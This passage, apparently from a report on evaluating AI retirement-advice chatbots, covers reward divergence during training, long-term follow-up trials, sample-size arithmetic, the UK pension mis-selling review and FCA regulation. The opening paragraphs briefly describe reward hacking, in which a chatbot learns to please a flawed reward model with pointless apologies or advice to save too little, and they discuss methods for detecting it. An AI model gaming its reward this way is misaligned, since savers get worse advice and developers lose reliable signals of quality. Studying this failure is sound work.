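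Checking often enough to find the peak can be expensive. The stronger judge Yang and colleagues used cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In their four main experiments, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the stronger judges' scores, but it would not have revealed the flaws in the rubric itself.

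Developers can also collect new ratings of the chatbot's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the chatbot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the divergence but helps less each time. New ratings can correct a reward model that has started to favour pointless apologies, because raters can see that they are pointless, but are much less likely to correct one that favours saving too little, because raters still won't see the effects.

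A single fall in a measure withheld from training may be noise, so developers should repeat the test with new savers before they discard a version. Even a steady rise doesn't prove that the advice is improving, since the reward and the withheld measure can both be based on the same mistake, such as an overestimate of stock returns.

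## Following users after release

Developers can discover a shared mistake like this only by comparing their predictions with what happens to real users. They have to decide before release what to record and who will keep the records, because the company may close before its users' outcomes are known.

### What to check, and when

| When | What to find out | Data needed | Main privacy problem | Who could keep the records |
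|---|---|---|---|---|
| After days | Whether the user understood the advice and acted on it | The reply, her own summary of it, her contribution rate | Conversations reveal illness, divorce and debt | The developer, with a copy for the user |
| After one year | Whether total saving rose, allowing for debt and fees | Pension, bank and credit records | A partner with a joint account has not agreed | An independent research institute |
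| After five years | Whether the change survived new jobs, withdrawals and second thoughts | Records from each pension provider she has used | She may have forgotten that she agreed | A university archive, with funding paid in advance |
| After decades | How well she can live, and for how long | Linked pension, tax and death records, plus surveys | A long financial history can identify someone without her name | A national statistics office |

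In the first days, contribution records are a better guide than people's own reports, which the UK AI Security Institute's trial relied on.

At a one-year follow-up, fees matter as well as saving and debt. Someone who earns $50,000 and raises her contribution by one percentage point of salary saves an extra $500 a year. If she also moves $50,000 of savings into a fund with an annual fee one percentage point higher, the move costs her the same amount.

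After five years, the pension provider of a user's former employer can see that money has left her account, but may not know whether she spent it or moved it to a new provider. Developers therefore need the new provider's records too. Over decades, tax records can show a retiree's income but not whether she has paid off her home or can afford care, so researchers should also interview a random sample of users every few years.

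Before randomly assigning users to a version of the chatbot, developers should ask them for permission to link their records. If developers ask afterwards, the advice may affect who agrees. Users should be able to refuse access to one source, such as their bank, without leaving the study. UK data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data longer for research if they have suitable safeguards. US law tightly restricts access to tax returns, so researchers there might have to work inside a government agency and take away only group averages.

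One organisation can keep users' names, another the advice and a third the financial records, with a code to link them. The advice record should include the date, the model version, the facts the user gave, the recommendation and the developers' predictions. Developers can then delete the rest of the conversation. They should send the records to the archive every year, since a company that is about to fail may not have the staff or money to do so.

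### Why users and non-users differ

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on saving, and that high earners save 13 percent of pay while low earners save 7 percent. High earners make up 60 percent of the chatbot's users but only 20 percent of non-users. Users then save 10.6 percent on average and non-users 8.2 percent, so the chatbot seems to raise saving by 2.4 percentage points.

Adjusting for income would remove the whole gap in this example. In practice, people may ask about pensions because they have just changed jobs, received an inheritance or had bad news about their health. Each of these could change how much they save whether or not they consult a chatbot, and pension records show little about these events. Comparing the same users before and after their first conversation doesn't help, because the event that led them to ask happened at about the same time.

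### Random access and random invitations

With randomised access, developers choose by lottery which users get the new version of the advice. The others keep the old version, and the developers compare the two groups for years. This is fair only while nobody knows which version is better. If everyone gets the new version after a year, from then on the trial can measure only the effect of getting it a year earlier.

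Developers often can't withhold a chatbot, because people can simply use a competitor's. They can instead run an encouragement trial, in which everyone may use the chatbot but a random half receive an invitation to a retirement check-up. Developers compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, including people who ignored the invitation. The effect on those who act because of the invitation is

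effect = (*Y*_invited − *Y*_others) / (*A*_invited − *A*_others)

where *Y* is a group's average saving rate and *A* is the share who act on the chatbot's advice. Suppose 18 percent of the invited group and 8 percent of the others act on it, and the groups save 9.06 and 9.00 percent of pay. The invitation raised average saving by only 0.06 points, but dividing by 0.10 gives an effect of 0.6 points on the people it persuaded to act.

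This calculation assumes that the invitation doesn't discourage anyone from using the advice and affects saving only through the advice. A message asking "Are you saving enough?" could lead someone to raise her contribution without opening the chatbot. Developers can reduce this problem by sending the other group the same message without the invitation. The result also doesn't measure the effect on the 8 percent who would have acted anyway, who may benefit more or less than the others.

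Developers should draw the sample from all members of a pension plan, if they can. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments on platforms include too many of the most active users and may miss inactive ones entirely.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²

Here *δ* is the difference the developers want to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of saving rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. The table uses an assumed *σ* of 8 percentage points and, for *δ*, the early and final estimates for automatic policies, 2.6 and 0.6 points.

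| Effect on people who act | People per group if everyone invited acts | People per group if a tenth act |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 points | 149 | about 14,800 |
| 0.6 points | 2,788 | about 279,000 |

If only a tenth of the invited group act, and nobody in the other group does, the average difference between the groups is a tenth as large as it would be if everyone invited acted. The trial then needs 100 times as many people to detect the difference as reliably.

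A trial planned around the first-year effect, with 149 people per group, would have only about a 10 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 points, so developers would probably mistakenly conclude that the advice had done nothing.

Developers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for what people saved before the trial. If saving rates before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the 279,000 falls to about 100,000. Doubling the share who act reduces the number needed by three-quarters. But if only half of the people agree to share their records, developers have to approach twice as many. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough people, but a small pension firm would have to join a shared trial.

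### How Britain measured pension losses before retirement

Harm from bad retirement advice can become clear long before the victims retire. Between 1988 and 1994, British salespeople persuaded many employees to give up company pensions for personal ones. These employees often lost their employer's contributions and a pension linked to their pay.

In 1994, regulators ordered a review of personal pension sales. According to Hansard's *Personal pension sales*, they planned to start with the cases most likely to involve losses. One regulator set up a unit for people whose pension seller had gone out of business. The review later turned to younger people, and firms had until 30 June 2002 to finish. Compliance Monitor's *Pensions review update* gives estimates of £7.5 billion in compensation for this phase and £4 billion for the priority cases.

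A minister told Parliament that by October 2002 the review had found losses in 1,099,907 cases and firms had paid compensation in 1,006,173 of them (Hansard, *Personal pensions sales*, 2002). The Independent's *Cost of pension mis-selling reaches £11.8bn, says FSA* puts total compensation at £11.8 billion, citing the Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time. It also reports that nearly two million people were compensated, many more than the official number of cases. Powell, a financial blogger, puts the total bill at £13.5 billion, which probably includes the estimated £2 billion cost of running the review.

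Powell also reports that most of the people compensated were still working. Reviewers could use client files and information from the clients to judge whether the advice had been suitable when the salesperson gave it. They could then estimate the loss by projecting both pensions to retirement.

Suppose a woman of 40 gave up a company pension that would cost £60,000 to replace when she is 60, and her personal pension now holds £15,000. If investments earn 5 percent a year, she needs £22,600 today to reach £60,000, so her loss is £7,600. The firm can pay that amount into her pension 20 years before she retires. At a 3 percent return her loss would be £18,200, and at 8 percent she would have no loss. The calculation therefore depends on a forecast, as simulated lifetimes do.

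These cases were easier to judge than much AI advice because reviewers knew what company pension each person had given up. A missed employer match or an expensive fund is similarly easy to judge. But if a chatbot recommends the wrong percentage in stocks, the file contains no obviously better alternative to compare it with.

In a later scandal, people left the British Steel Pension Scheme after poor advice, and waiting for complaints would have missed many of them. According to the FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers*, many former members had still not complained by 2021. Some didn't know whether their advice had been unsuitable, and others felt uncomfortable complaining to their adviser. In 2022 the FCA confirmed a redress scheme that made firms review the advice themselves. The FCA's *Over £100m in redress offered to former British Steel pension scheme members* reports offers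 of £106 million to 1,870 people, an average of about £57,000.

Chatbot developers should have financial planners review a random sample of past advice every year, whether or not anyone has complained. This is possible only if the developers have kept records of the advice.

### What regulators ask for

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required UK financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Firms must monitor those outcomes and report the results to their board or other governing body.

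The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), which draws on board reports and a survey of 56 firms, criticises some firms for treating sales conversions or completed reviews as signs that customers were doing well, without defining a good or bad outcome. Others relied on measures that revealed problems late, or agreed on a remedy but never tested whether it worked. The FCA preferred firms that defined good outcomes for each product and for each stage, from joining to leaving. It also praised a firm that studied the applicants it had rejected, found that some sales channels were sending people with too little income or savings, and ended two paid partnerships.

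One of the FCA's examples of good practice is less useful for retirement advice. A firm introduced a chat service, later adding AI to direct customers to the right team, and cut its average first response time from 22 hours to under two minutes. That improved customer support, but a faster response doesn't show whether a pension saver received good advice.

These duties apply to firms the FCA regulates, which generally excludes the makers of general-purpose chatbots. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), a solicitor disputes the FCA's position that people who use these chatbots are not receiving regulated financial advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board requested from executive director Sheldon Mills to examine how AI affects consumer finance, recommended that the FCA consider reviewing the use of general-purpose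 chatbots for pensions, savings and debt within three to six months, or by January 2027. Mills also wants the FCA to consider monitoring how much people rely on AI and any evidence of harm, and to expect regulated firms to keep testing AI systems after release. He warns that once AI makes continuous decisions for people, a single act of consent may not be enough, and users may lose money before they notice.

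So far, the FCA has asked chatbot makers for less than that. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reports that Jessica Rusu, the regulator's chief data officer, called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" in an October speech. Grice adds that 40 percent of young investors wrongly believe the FCA regulates chatbots. Better disclaimers could correct that belief, but they won't show whether the advice works. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA is adding six of Mills's recommendations to its existing work and plans to test how firms use AI.

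US rules focus more on the advice itself. Regulation Best Interest doesn't generally require a broker to keep monitoring an account after making a recommendation. Registered investment advisers have a continuing duty, which can include monitoring, but they don't have to show that their clients as a group ended up better off. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and advisers to remove or neutralise conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology, including AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. How far these rules apply to a general-purpose chatbot is unsettled.

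### Testing the method, not the model

Long follow-up comes too late to improve the chatbot that gave the advice. It is mainly useful for checking whether the developers' surrogate index or simulator predicted the results correctly, because they may still be using the same methods to judge new models. The experts at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that companies can't validate an index without some long experiments.

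Developers should save their predictions before the results arrive so that they can later work out which assumptions were wrong. Suppose a simulator predicts that users will save $5,000 a year, earn 5 percent and have $27,600 after five years, but they end up with only $20,400. When the developers rerun the simulation with the market's actual 1 percent return, it gives $25,500, so poor returns explain $2,100 of the shortfall. The other $5,100 arose because users saved about $4,000 a year instead of $5,000. Developers can correct that assumption in the simulator and then retest their current chatbot.

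Participants in the workshop generally thought that an index works well only for experiments similar to those used to build it. An index that correctly predicts how advice affects contributions may be wrong about how it affects withdrawals at age 70, so developers need separate long trials for the most important kinds of advice.

Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, which leaves few extreme cases for testing an index. Developers can avoid this by continuing to follow people after the harmful advice stops. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies often keep updating the product during a long experiment. A trial of a chatbot that changes every few months measures the effect of the whole series of versions. Developers who record which version gave each piece of advice and start a new randomised group every year can at least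 see whether later versions have different early effects.

### Preferring advice that people can undo

Until long trials produce results, developers should somewhat favor advice that users can reverse. Suppose a permanent step has a 60 percent chance of making a retiree $1,000 a year better off for 20 years and a 40 percent chance of making her $1,000 a year worse off. A reversible step has the same chance of being right, but she gains or loses only $800 a year. If a check after two years shows that the step was wrong, she can stop.

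| | Total if right | Total if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent step | +$20,000 | −$20,000 | +$4,000 |
| Reversible step, checked after two years | +$16,000 | −$1,600 | +$8,960 |
| Reversible step, never checked | +$16,000 | −$16,000 | +$3,200 |

The reversible step is better only if someone checks. Without follow-up, it has a lower average than the permanent one.

Giving up a company pension is usually permanent, and so is buying an annuity, which exchanges savings for a guaranteed lifetime income. But a saver who raises her contribution rate can lower it next month, although she may be unable to withdraw what she has already paid in. Doing nothing can also be permanent, since an employee who misses this year's employer match usually can't claim it later. When it is unclear how much an employee should save, a chatbot can recommend contributing enough to get the match now and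 considering a further increase in a year.

Some permanent steps are still worth taking. An annuity protects a retiree who lives to 100, and she may find the decision harder at 85 than at 70. If the evidence for buying one is weak, she could put a third of her savings into an annuity now and decide about the rest in two years, though annuities may cost more by then.
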